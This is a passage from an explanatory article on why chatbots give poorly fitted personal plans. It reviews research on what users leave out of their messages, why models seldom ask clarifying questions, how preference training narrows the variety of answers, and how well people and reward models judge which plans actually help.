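Including five facts in the questions closed roughly half of the gap or more in finance and over a third in health, though Kempermann and colleagues call the impact minimal. Part of the remaining gap may come from the nine factors the questions still left out, and part from answers that didn't use the five facts provided, but the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

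It made no significant difference whether the facts were the most relevant or the most likely to come up. The two lists were similar, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five factors in health and 3.75 in finance. Income, debt and savings were the top three factors in both lists for every finance topic. The main difference was family situation, which professionals put in the top five for all four finance topics but users did for only one.

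This suggests that people have a fairly good idea of what an adviser needs to know, at least when they are shown a list of 14 factors. People typing into a chat window have no such list. The factors are also broad, so someone willing to mention their "health status" might write "I'm generally healthy" and leave out an eating disorder.

### What people write

Real messages are often short. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 health conversations from public chatbot datasets. The average user message was about 18 words (24 tokens), and 55% of the conversations ended after one message and one answer. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, including describing their own situation. In mental health conversations, though, people often described the problem that worried them. Short factual questions bring down the average,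 so someone asking for a plan may write more. Even so, most people in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey described their finances without giving a dollar amount.

Web search doesn't fully make up for detail missing from a user's message. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested this with vague questions about pictures, such as "How do I do this?" Models with web search scored 55.6 on the questions as people had written them. When the questions spelled out what the person meant, models scored 57.6 without search and 59.7 with it. The differences are small, but web search would help the nurse even less, because the nurse's shifts aren't on the web.

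### Not knowing what matters

People often discover what they should have mentioned only when they see an answer that lacks it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers for two weeks as they used a deep research agent, an AI system that searches repeatedly and then writes a long report. In 176 of the 203 cases the team found where a researcher rewrote a question after reading the answer, the final version contained information missing from the original.

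The researchers had added limits such as a time period or population in 45% of these 176 cases, precise technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. There were only three researchers, asking about research, and the count excludes questions they never rewrote. Still, they were trained to ask precise questions, and someone planning a first marathon has less idea of what a coach would want to know.

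An answer to a vague question can also look as sound as an answer to a detailed one. When Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions, the agents' reports met the original need less well, but their citations were no less accurate, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

Patients also leave things out when they talk to human professionals. *Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers*, a systematic review, collected patients' reasons for not telling clinicians about treatments such as herbal remedies from 25 studies. The most common reason was fear of disapproval, followed by the clinician not asking and the patient thinking it unimportant. In the few studies of why patients did tell, the most common reason was that the clinician had asked. A clarifying question from a language model might also prompt users to mention what they would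 otherwise leave out.

### The work of writing it down

Even users who know what matters may not think it worth typing. Castro and colleagues model this as a trade-off between the effort of describing yourself and how well the result fits. In their model, users close to the average say nothing about themselves and accept the default output. More unusual users write more, and the most unusual do the task themselves. The output fits worst for users who are unusual enough for the default to suit them badly but not quite unusual enough to think a longer message worthwhile.

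The model assumes that users know what the default output will be and can do the task well without AI. Neither is likely to be true of someone who asks for a plan because they don't know how to make one. They may underestimate how poorly the default plan will suit them, and so put too little in the request even by their own standards.

There is less direct evidence about effort than about the other reasons. The short messages Paruchuri and colleagues found are consistent with people saving effort, but equally consistent with people not knowing what to add. Effort can also make people share more. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) found that students using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting emails considered the time and effort of protecting private details. Removing a fact that is already in a document takes more work than leaving it in. Storing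 information about users could reduce how much they have to type.

### Facts people would rather not share

*Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports on two online surveys of 4,510 US adults. Most participants said they had withheld at least one of seven kinds of medically relevant information from a clinician. Common reasons were not wanting to be judged and not wanting to hear how harmful their behaviour was. Facts that people are ashamed of, such as heavy drinking or an eating disorder, can make a standard plan dangerous.

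A chatbot may seem less likely to judge, but users have other worries about it. Some participants in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), an interview study with people who had experienced depression, reworded their questions to reveal less. One would not have described traumatic experiences to a chatbot.

People sometimes share personal details despite their worries, though. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. A chatbot's tone may affect how much people reveal. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed to understand them.

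People are more reluctant to hand over their data in bulk. On average, respondents in the survey by Tran and colleagues were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even for more personal answers or a subscription worth $200 a month. The nurse might tell ChatGPT about her late shifts but refuse to connect the account that holds her rota.

A plan can allow for some private facts that the user doesn't disclose. The weight-loss answer could have begun with its warning about disordered eating and offered a different first step to anyone the warning applied to. A 17-year-old recovering from anorexia could then have followed that step without telling the chatbot about the illness.

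## Why the model answers instead of asking

A clarifying question can bring out facts that people would otherwise omit, but chatbots seldom ask one. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) studied 16,447 opening messages from public chat logs in which people wanted help with a non-healthcare decision about their own situation. By an automated count, about 8% of the replies contained a clarifying question.

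Whether a chatbot asked a question depended more on how a message was phrased than on how much it left out. Chatbots asked a question in 11.9% of replies to short, vague messages about the person's own situation. They did so in 8.1% of replies to long messages with few usable details, which is not clearly different from the 6.7% for ordinary messages. Only 19% of the long messages got a direct answer, compared with 67% of ordinary ones. So someone who writes three paragraphs about a stressful job without mentioning their working hours may get neither a usable plan nor a question.

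Those logs come from older models, and newer ones vary widely. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models office tasks that lacked a piece of information, along with a tool for asking the user. Each model had 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. All three models now have successors. Some products ask by design, such as OpenAI's deep research tool (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Is That Clear?*). Developers evidently have considerable control over how often a model asks.

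### How preference training can discourage questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that models learn not to ask because raters compare single replies. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the nurse's request for a weekly plan. One is a complete timetable with two hours of study every weekday evening, and the other asks which hours she has free. The rater has to choose before the nurse can answer, and picks the timetable because it already looks useful.

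Preference training on many such choices makes complete answers more likely, so the model in effect learns to guess instead of asking. A question could lead to a plan that fits the nurse better, but a rater who sees only the next reply gives it no credit for that.

Zhang and colleagues offer this as speculation, and direct evidence for it is limited. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) describes an experiment in which Mistral 7B, a small open model, received further preference training. The longer the training lasted, the less the model's use of clarifying questions matched people's (a correlation of −0.78). Training on example replies had no such effect. This fits the explanation, but the preference data may have contained few good questions, in which case a different way of rating replies would not have helped.

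### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to put off the judgement until the user has replied and the model has answered. For each request, the method takes several users who meant different things by it. Each user answers the model's clarifying question, and the model gives each of them a final answer. The question's score is the share of users who get what they wanted:

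$$\text{score of a question} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{final answer to user } i = \text{answer user } i \text{ wanted}]$$

A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user receives the same answer. If a request has four meanings, a direct answer can satisfy only one user in four, so it scores at most 0.25. A question that leads three of the four to the right answer scores 0.75. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model doesn't learn to ask when asking doesn't improve the score. Preference training then uses these scores in place of a rater's view of the first reply.

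Zhang and colleagues tested the method on factual questions that people had typed into Google, with short answers from Wikipedia. They did not test it on plans. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 accepted answers each. Language models simulated the users. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which rise when the model finds the answers users wanted and fall when it gives wrong ones.

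| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, after further training with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, after further training on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, after training on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

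Training on later answers raised scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points over training with the ordinary reward model, which had learned from comparisons of single replies. Considering the next turn therefore taught the models to ask better questions. The simulated users knew which answer they wanted, and some of the gain may come from their hinting at it, since scores rose even for questions with only one meaning.

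We can't tell from models that always ask whether the method teaches a model *when* to ask. The Llama 2 model that had a choice asked about 56% of the time. In 53.7% of cases, its decision matched the human label for whether the question was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was somewhat better at identifying questions it could safely answer straight away (61.9%, against 55.4% at random). *CLEAT* (2026) reports that a model trained with a later method makes the right decision 84% of the time, though on a different set of requests.

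Developers can't check a study plan against a correct answer in Wikipedia. A developer could write a profile of the nurse, have a language model play her, and score the final plan against the profile. That would reward the planning model for asking about her shifts. But the score would depend on human raters or AI judges, and the exercise studies showed that even specialists agree little on whether a plan suits somebody.

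### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model might fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is missing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested this on ten models with 1,000 questions from one of the collections that Zhang and colleagues used. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, as "Who was the president?" is when no year is given. The models had to answer the questions and, in a separate test, say whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows results for five of the models.

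| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks the user about ambiguous questions | Asks when given retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

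Nine of the ten models called more than half of the ambiguous questions ambiguous (GPT-4 was the exception, at 15%), but none asked the user about more than 4.9% of them. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they recognise ambiguity less well than the first result suggests. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones.

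Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages about each question. The passages made answers more accurate, but most models asked even less often. Su and Cardie think the models treat the extra text as a sign that they can answer. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web before writing a study plan might find the whole syllabus but nothing about the nurse's rota, and still write the plan without asking.

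The test probably understates how often these models would ask in ordinary use, because the prompt told them to answer. The models tested are also old. Still, if a model can often spot a gap when asked to look for one, its failure to ask is partly a matter of behaviour, which an instruction or a different reward could change without making the model better at noticing gaps.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. It tested 18 models on planning trips for simulated travellers, and at every turn a model could write an itinerary, ask for clarification or say that the request was impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest planner overall, chose the right kind of response to ambiguous requests 77% of the time. That is far above the asking rates in Su and Cardie's test, although the models and tasks also differ. Litvak and Leqi's results suggest that gaps may also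 be harder to notice in requests for advice than in trivia questions.

### Using the user's reply

Asking helps only if the model then makes good use of the reply. In a companion study, Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, measured the two steps separately:

$$P(\text{asks and answers correctly}) = P(\text{asks}) \times P(\text{answers correctly} \mid \text{asks})$$

The study used conversations about companies' financial tables. In one, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales, the assistant asks which product, and the user says frozen kefir. The model still has to find the sales for both years, subtract the earlier figure from the later one and divide by the earlier figure.

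Training on example conversations made Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 ask for clarification much more often, but their final answers after asking were usually wrong. Llama 3 went from asking for clarification on about 0.3% of the ambiguous questions to 68.1%, and Qwen2.5 went from about 5.3% to 71.3%. When the models did ask, Llama 3's final answer was correct 28.4% of the time and Qwen2.5's 18.0%. Llama 3 therefore both asked and answered correctly in 19.4% of cases, and Qwen2.5 in 12.8%. At the same accuracy, Llama 3 would have got only about 28% right even if it had asked every time.

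These numbers make the second step look worse than it is. When a model asked the wrong question, the simulated user replied "irrelevant", so some of the failures come from bad questions rather than ignored replies. The models were also small and got fewer than 40% of the clear questions right, so the sums were hard for them with or without a conversation.

Larger models have some of the same trouble with actual plans. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's revised itineraries scored only 0.72 out of 1 for meeting the changed requirements after the traveller clarified an ambiguous request. A chatbot could ask the nurse about her shifts, receive the full rota, and still schedule statistics for an evening when she works.

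### What asking costs

The nurse has no plan until she answers the model's questions, and each extra question gives her another reason to give up. More questions don't necessarily produce better results, either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew.

A few good questions seem to bother people very little. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions before it answered. Only 17% of this half agreed that answering took extra effort. The group that got questions felt better understood than the other group and was slightly more satisfied (5.3 out of 7, against 4.9). It also asked for fewer changes to suit personal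 preferences. But the researchers had screened the questions for relevance, and each took one click to answer.

The questions also made people check less. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a requirement in the written brief. In the smart lock task, for instance, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited that choice but would take two weeks to arrive, when the limit in the brief was one week.

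| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People accepted more of the correct answers, which is good because the questions had made those answers fit them better. But they also accepted more answers that contained errors, especially errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the answers with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was somewhere else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. The nurse might look less carefully at her evenings because the chatbot had asked about them. Nobody in the study had to live with the decision, though, and people may check more carefully when the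 plan is their own.

Some people would also rather react to a draft than answer questions. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied conversations where one person told another what to build in Minecraft. When an instruction was unclear, the builders usually placed the blocks first and then asked a question such as "like that?", which sometimes meant redoing a lot of work. But they asked first when they lacked a basic fact about the task, such as which colour to use.

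### Three ways to answer the nurse

A chatbot that gets the nurse's request could ask first, write a draft that states its assumptions, or write a draft and then ask about it. Each would bring out different facts. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likeable chatbots are, includes simulated users who prefer each approach, but its designers made up those preferences.

| Approach | What the nurse might see | What she would probably mention | What could go wrong |
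|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "When is the exam, and which hours are you usually free?" | The seven weeks, her shifts and the hours her children take up | She leaves without a plan, or trusts the plan too much |
| Draft with stated assumptions | A timetable that assumes 12 weeks, free evenings and equal time for every topic | Any of these that she notices is wrong, including the equal time for statistics | She skips the assumptions and follows the timetable |
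| Draft, then ask | A sample week, then "Which of these sessions couldn't you make?" | The sessions that clash with shifts or bedtimes | She keeps the draft without replying, or the model revises it badly |

If the chatbot asked questions first, it wouldn't find out about the failed statistics paper unless it also asked whether she had taken the exam before. Stating the assumption that every topic gets equal time might bring up the failure without her having to volunteer it. The question about sessions is the easiest to answer, but it doesn't reveal the exam date. None of the three approaches reveals what happens when a child is ill, unless the chatbot raises it.

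Which approach works best depends heavily on how many people reply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a compromise plan scores 6.2, a plan that fits scores 9.2, and 60% of people answer a question that follows a draft. The other 40% keep the compromise plan, so the average is 0.6 × 9.2 + 0.4 × 6.2 = 8.0. If only 40% of people correct a stated assumption, that approach averages 7.4. People who don't answer an opening question get no plan, which counts as 0, so asking first averages 8.3 if 90% of people answer and 7.4 if 80% do. Asking first beats a draft with a question only if more than about 87% answer. These studies don't measure reply rates for personal plans, so we can't tell which approach is best.

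It also matters when the model gets the missing information. Gulati and colleagues gave AI agents a missing fact about the goal of a task. When agents got it a tenth of the way through, they succeeded at least once in three tries on 78% of tasks, compared with 40% when they never got it. By 70% of the way through, the fact no longer helped. An agent may have done work it can't undo by then, whereas a chatbot can replace a draft timetable in seconds. For the nurse, a question after the draft is still early, but a question after she has followed the wrong plan for three weeks is late.

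The case for asking first is much stronger when a wrong draft could do harm. Someone who ignores a question asked after the draft still has the draft, and for the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, a standard weight-loss plan is worse than no plan. A bad study timetable mostly wastes time, so the chatbot could ask for the exam date and free hours, write the plan, and list its other assumptions. It could then ask the nurse to compare the timetable with her rota, which might offset some of the lost checking. Zheng and colleagues suggest a prompt of this kind but did not test one.

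## What training rewards in a plan

Preference training can affect what a plan contains as well as whether the model asks a question first. Suppose a model tells the nurse to study for two hours every weekday evening. Raters may prefer answers that resemble ones they have seen before, which would push models towards the most common study plan, perhaps this one, even when rarer ones are just as good. Raters may also choose plans that look useful because they can't tell which ones work. Researchers have tested both ideas, but mostly on metaphors, stories and quiz questions.

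### Why familiar answers might win

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to favour familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. They base this on findings from psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A rater who has seen many timetables built around weekday evenings may approve another at a glance, while a timetable with five hours on Sunday and none on Monday takes more thought.

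To work out what such a bias would do to a model, Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the score of an answer, leaving aside noise, as:

$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here y is an answer to a particular request, q(y) is its true quality, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the pretrained model would write it. This probability stands in for typicality, because pretraining makes common text more probable. α is the strength of the bias, and it is 0 if raters don't care about familiarity.

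Preference training usually does more than maximise the score. It also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, since a model that moved too far could drift into odd text that happens to score well. If the strength of the penalty is β, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by an exponential of its score:

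$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This works because the sum equals a constant minus β times a measure of how far π is from that distribution, so it is highest when the two match. Part of the score is α log π_ref(y), and the exponential of that part divided by β is π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Substituting the whole score therefore gives:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

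When there is no bias, the exponent is 1 and training changes an answer's probability only according to its quality. Any positive bias raises the exponent above 1, so answers that were already likely gain probability at the expense of the rest.

Suppose the pretrained model would answer the nurse's message with one of three plans, and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. A rater who sees only her message has no reason to think any of the three is better, so the quality term is the same for all three and cancels out.

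| Plan | Before preference training | Squared | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening sessions | 60% | 0.36 | 78% |
| Short daily sessions | 30% | 0.09 | 20% |
| Sessions on days off | 10% | 0.01 | 2% |

The last column divides each square by the sum of the squares, 0.46. The plan that would probably suit the nurse best was already unlikely before preference training and is rare after it. If she sent the same message in five separate conversations, she would see that plan at least once about 41% of the time before the training and about 10% of the time afterwards.

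A model trained on biased ratings can still learn to fit plans to people if the difference in quality is large enough to outweigh the bias. If the request mentioned her shifts, a rater could see that sessions on days off were better. To become as likely as evening sessions, that plan would have to be better by about 1.8β without the bias, and by about 3.6β, twice as much, with an exponent of 2.

### Evidence that raters have this bias

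Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that human raters had scored for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with one large pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

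But the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to prefer it. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so plugging them directly into the formula would not give the exponent. The exponent of 2 in the example is only an illustration.

If the bias is real, more ratings from the same kind of rater won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicted raters' preferences perfectly would still score conventional answers higher, because the raters prefer them.

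### How much models repeat themselves

Post-trained models give similar answers when they get the same open-ended request many times, though researchers disagree about how similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail.

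The researchers compared answers using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how close the lists were. A score of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction, and unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

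The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers and saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models, several of them newer, and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to.

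Of the 750 new answers, 80.5% used a river metaphor. Less common metaphors included a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%), a weaver (13.6%) and a glacier (2.9%). The figures total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In a set of 2,150 answers that the original team shared, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. So one answer dominated, and the "second cluster" was a small minority. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the clusters more cautiously, as two regions that stand out in a plot.

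Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise the comparison with unrelated answers. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they are similar even if their ideas differ. When the team compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The models' answers are therefore more alike than the shared request explains, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

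The same problem would affect study plans. Two timetables for the same exam would both mention weeks, topics and practice papers, so they could score above 0.8 even if one required free evenings and the other didn't.

It's also unclear whether people would give more varied answers. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, and a group of people might well choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but discarded the responses because they suspected language models had written most of them.

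Rewording the request helped somewhat. The team tried five rewordings on 12 topics. One asked the model to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The team didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

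### Where the variety disappears

If raters' typicality bias were the main cause, models should lose most of their variety during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with Olmo 3, a family of open models with a released copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

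| Version of Olmo 3 | Training on example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both lost more variety from training on example answers than from preference training. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the sources of the examples. Think trained on answers from only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct still lost 23 points during preference training, but a GPT model had judged some of its preference pairs, so human taste can't fully explain that loss either.

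Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the team measured variety again after removing the wrong ones. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, but in a programming test only 38% did, so most of the variety lost there had come from wrong answers. The 16 stories per prompt went from the equivalent of about seven distinct stories to between two and three, yet an AI judge preferred the less varied stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

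Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the convergence starts even earlier, in pretraining. They first gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to models at different stages of post-training. After training on example answers, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages increased it only slightly.

Next, they trained a small pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The trained model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five topics, and it could not have copied those comparisons from these examples.

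They then tried to change the model's usual comparisons. One extra example that used the usual comparison raised its share to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. One example that compared time to a sandwich had almost no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only after it was given five to seven copies.

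The last test used pretrained models with no further training. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama's continuations were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its continuations, and two other models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the markers dividing a chat into turns also make a model's answers more alike, even when the program picks tokens more randomly.

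These results partly fit the formula, since an exponent above 1 can only strengthen preferences the pretrained model already has. But they suggest that raters' taste matters less. The standard study timetable may already dominate the exam guides and advice pages in the pretraining text, and the chat format may be enough to make the model produce it. In that case, less biased raters would make only a modest difference.

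Later training has some influence, though. For some topics, Llama's most common metaphor changed between the pretrained model and the finished chatbot. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that training on example answers can leave a model either less varied or more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data. Fortier and colleagues studied only metaphors in detail, and a study plan has many more parts that could vary.

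### Varied plans and plans that fit

These experiments repeat one request and count the different answers, so they measure variety rather than fit. If the nurse sends her original message 50 times and gets a plan of short daily sessions every time, the model may be choosing well, since that plan had the highest average usefulness in the earlier example. Testing for fit means changing the facts in the message and checking whether the plan changes in the right way.

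Typicality bias could even help someone who gives the facts. Suppose the nurse mentions her shifts, and the pretrained model would then suggest sessions on days off 60% of the time, short daily sessions 30% and evening sessions 10%. An exponent of 2 raises the probability of sessions on days off, the plan that fits her, from 60% to 78%. The bias hurts her only if the evening timetable is still the most typical answer after she mentions her shifts.

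For people who want more variety, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers, for example five, along with the probability of each. This helps because the typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set, rather than the stock joke that "tell me a joke" typically gets. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did, and human ratings rose by about a quarter. They also tested it on simulated conversations and questions with many valid answers, but not on plans.

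Asking for probabilities may add little to the variety of a model's answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model scored 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. A user who wants alternatives can therefore probably just ask for several.

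Developers can also change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep rare but high-quality answers in the preference data or reward novelty directly. Novelty matters less in a study plan than in a poem. A list of five plans would help the nurse if one avoided weekday evenings, but not if they all began at six o'clock, however original they were.

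### Picking the plan that works

Even raters who don't favour familiar plans can reward good ones only if they can recognise them. Balepur and colleagues tested whether people can do this in their experiment with maths and trivia questions. They built an interface called Planorama, which had 300 questions and two plans for each. Four language models wrote the plans.

For each question, a participant saw both plans and chose the one they expected would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or marked a tie. Planorama then gave them one of the two at random and showed it one step at a time. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. The team could therefore compare people's preferences with how well the plans worked.

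A plan counted as more helpful if people answered more accurately and faster with it, adjusting for their skill. The table shows how often each method picked the more helpful of the two plans. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method of choosing | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most participants preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful | 58.7% | 56.3% |
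| The plan that worked better for an AI agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plan a reward model scored higher (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

No method reached 63%. On trivia, the reward models agreed with participants' preferences 60% to 66% of the time, clearly more often than they identified the plan that helped. This is to be expected from their training.

These percentages probably understate how well people judge plans. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the team must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. There were also only about 150 questions of each type, so chance alone could move a figure by around eight points, and the table can't show which method is best.

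A second result doesn't depend on those labels. Because Planorama assigned plans at random, some people got the plan they had chosen and others got the one they had rejected. The two groups did about equally well, with few clear differences in accuracy or speed. So people's choices did not reflect private knowledge of which plan would help them personally. A chatbot that tried to personalise plans by learning each participant's taste would not have helped them much.

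### What makes a plan look helpful

Balepur and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which plans people preferred. Participants liked shorter plans with fewer steps and, on trivia questions, plans that reused words from the question. GPT-4o and the reward models favoured reused words in both maths and trivia but, unlike the participants, preferred plans with more steps on trivia.

Five simple features of this kind explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences and 37% to 58% in the models' preferences, but at most about 5% of the variation in how much a plan helped people. A reward model's scores may therefore depend more on surface features than the human judgements it learned from do. Shorter plans did help people with trivia, though, so brevity was not always a misleading cue.

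If reward models treat study plans the same way, a generic plan could score well by repeating the request. A timetable titled "Your weekly plan to study for an exam while working" shares many words with the nurse's message, whether or not the sessions fit around her work.

The team also read all 129 cases in which most participants preferred the less helpful plan. In one maths question, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, and the user has to work out how many three-pointers she made per game. One plan started with totals for all 15 games, and the other started with the average points per game. Most participants preferred the plan with totals, which the researchers think used the more familiar method. Only 30% of the people who followed it got the answer right first time, while everyone who followed the other plan did. This looks like typicality bias, although it is a single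 question with few attempts.

Other flaws appeared only when somebody tried the plan. One trivia question was about the notable works of film director Andrew Stanton. Participants preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his major films. Five people typed the phrase into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other.

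It's hard to know how far this applies to plans for people's lives. In some ways, people should be better at judging those. Without trying the plan, the nurse can see that a Tuesday evening session clashes with her late shift, whereas Planorama's participants could not have known how a search tool would respond. But she may not foresee that by the fourth week she will be too tired to study after the children's bedtime.

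### Liking the adviser with the worse advice

People can also like an adviser's manner even when the advice is worse. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, asked people at a university to play an investor, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B asked about their preferences and then discussed four companies with them, one at a time. Each participant ranked the companies, and the researchers correlated that ranking with a financial expert's ranking for the same investor, where 1 meant the same order and 0 meant no relation.

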